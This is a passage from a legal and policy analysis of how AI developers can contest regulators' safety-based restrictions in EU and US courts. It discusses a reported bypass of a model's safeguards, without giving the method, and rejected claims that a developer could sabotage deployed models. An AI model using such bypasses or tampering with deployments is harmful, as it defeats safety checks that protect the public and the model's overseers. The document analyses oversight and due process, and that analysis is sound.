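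In an urgent case, the Commission can act before hearing the developer, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. This presumably covers interim measures that keep a model off the market. A developer would have a strong complaint if the Commission blocked its model and still had not given it a hearing a month later.

After that, the developer can go to court. The General Court hears such cases first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. The developer normally has two months to sue. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers.

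EU judges do not usually redo complicated scientific assessments, but in *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that they must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusion. In the hospital example, a judge would probably not choose between two estimates of how many attacks a filter stops, but could cancel a decision that cited six successes and ignored 54 failures.

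The judges have wider powers over fines. Article 101 of the AI Act lets them cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one.

A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision. The developer can ask the court to suspend it, but has to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage. Unless lost revenue threatens the company's survival, EU courts rarely accept it as irreparable, because the company could claim the money back later. Judgments often take more than a year, so even if the developer wins, the model is probably out of date by then.

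### How American courts review a prediction

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets companies challenge most final decisions by federal agencies. A court has to cancel a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The Supreme Court said in 1983 that this includes decisions where the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement.

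In the hospital example, the developer has evidence that its filters stop 99% of attacks, and the regulator assumed 95%. If the regulator never mentioned the developer's evidence, it would probably lose because it ignored an important part of the problem. If it explained that the developer had tested the filters only against unskilled attackers, it would probably win, even if some experts disagreed.

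The Supreme Court gave agencies even more room for scientific predictions in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, also from 1983. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the environmental effects of nuclear power. It assumed that waste in permanent underground storage would release no radiation, although nobody had yet built such a store. The Court unanimously upheld the rule, holding that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". It also found that the agency had discussed the uncertainty openly, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and balanced it with cautious assumptions elsewhere.

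Predicting what people will do with a new AI model fits that description closely. A developer that disputes only the regulator's forecast is therefore unlikely to win in an American court if the regulator has explained its reasoning and admitted what it does not know. The developer has its best chance of changing a forecast earlier, while the regulator is still willing to look at new evidence. Even when a developer wins in court, the judge usually sends the decision back to the regulator, which may reach the same result with better reasons.

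Judges defer much less to an agency on what a statute means. Until 2024, they accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently for years, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to the agency.

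This makes the wording of an AI law more important. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, a judge would decide what counts as an "imminent" risk but would still defer to the Secretary of Commerce on how likely the harm was. A developer would therefore be better off disputing the meaning of "imminent" than the Secretary's estimate of that likelihood.

### A prediction that failed in court

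Deference has limits, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it, and his department formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The government defended the designation as a prediction within its special expertise, much as the nuclear regulator had done, although this case did not concern a safety evaluation.

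On 27 August the court ruled that the designation failed even under "maximum deference", because the government had given no real reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The only risk assessment was a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's own rules assigned the assessment to a different official. The memo's author was negotiating a contract with Anthropic at the time, and the day after the designation became final, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

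The memo's main claim, that Anthropic could switch off or alter a model during a military operation, was also wrong, because the company had no access to models once they were on the department's systems. The government later dropped the claim, and it offered no evidence that deliberate tampering would get past the tests it runs on each new model before use. Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding in a letter, but nobody showed it the reasons until it sued.

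The court held that this violated the company's constitutional right to due process. Unless the matter is urgent, the government must warn an organisation before labelling it a national security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing. An AI regulator that sent its draft findings to the developer a week before acting would meet much of this requirement and might avoid an embarrassing mistake.

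The decision is less useful to a developer facing a careful regulator, because here the government had almost no evidence and the court found that it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling. A narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still pending in a federal appeals court in Washington the day after the decision (Fortune, 2026). The ruling took six months, although an earlier temporary order protected the company for much of that time.

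### The export letter of June 2026

Anthropic's other dispute with the government that year was closer to one over a test result. On 9 June, the company released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

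Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access partway through its evaluation.

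The government did not publish the letter, but two news agencies saw copies. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws about such risks (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). These accounts can both be true if the letter described the risk in the law's wording without giving evidence for it.

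Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, supports that reading. The company said the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It understood that the government had learned of a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic did not deny that the method worked, but argued that it was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. In its view, recalling a model over such a finding would stop almost every new release in the industry.

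Both sides agreed that someone had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about whether this made the world more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had written the report behind the government's concern. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

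If these results are right, they answer the concern about that report very well, because an attacker gains little from a model that does what free or older models already do. They are weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The government had some reason to act quickly, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert. A serious way around Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public those abilities.

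A neutral team could have settled much of this in a few days by trying the method on harder tasks and comparing Fable 5 with other models. Instead, the two sides negotiated, with Anthropic's technical staff meeting officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter of 12 June.

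Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity in return for the end of the controls.

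Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the government changed its mind about the evidence or got the promises it wanted. It has not published a finding on whether the bypass was dangerous, so the next developer cannot tell how serious a bypass has to be before the government acts. Anthropic has proposed that the industry score each bypass on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. A regulator could adopt a scale like this, as long as the developer did not assign the scores.

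### Could a court have reviewed the letter?

Export-control law rules out ordinary court review. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the US Code exempts government actions under that Act from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rules on court review. Its two exceptions concern hearings before penalties. A company that receives such a letter therefore cannot simply ask a judge to cancel it as arbitrary, however weak the evidence is.

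It can still argue that the government went beyond its legal powers. An article on the legal site Lawfare, about fees for exporting computer chips, takes the view that courts can review the Commerce Department's authority even though the ordinary route is closed. Anthropic would have had something to work with. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), which the law firm Mayer Brown wrote, lists several doubts about the letter:

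- The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely.
- Congress was considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
- The rule on military intelligence users applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national in the world.

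An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also questions whether the letter fits the legal meaning of an export. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's legal authority "plausible", though he found the facts unclear. After *Loper Bright*, the department's three earlier opinions would probably hurt its case, because judges give more weight to an agency's long-held interpretation than to a new one.

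But this kind of claim rarely succeeds. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass in football. Anthropic's claim of this kind failed in the supply-chain case, though the company won on most of its other claims.

The company could also have made a constitutional claim, since section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims. It could have argued, as it did in the supply-chain case, that the government should have shown it the evidence and let it respond. The government would have replied that the matter was urgent because the public was already using the model. That argument is fair for the first day or two, but it gets weaker with each week that officials fail to put their evidence in writing.

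No judge ruled on any of this. Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, has developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. It sued on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the letter, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act. A week later the government lifted the controls and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

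A developer has even less to challenge when the government only asks. In the same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. There was no order for a judge to cancel, but a company may not feel free to refuse when its rival's best models have just gone offline.

The FRONTIER Act would close only part of this gap. It bars other federal restrictions only when they are based on an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, so the department could claim the bar did not apply. A binding protocol would need to cover any restriction the government places on a model because of a test result, whatever law it uses. The government should have to give the developer the evidence in writing within a few days and allow a quick retest. A court should then be able to review the order in the ordinary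 way, with a closed hearing for classified material.
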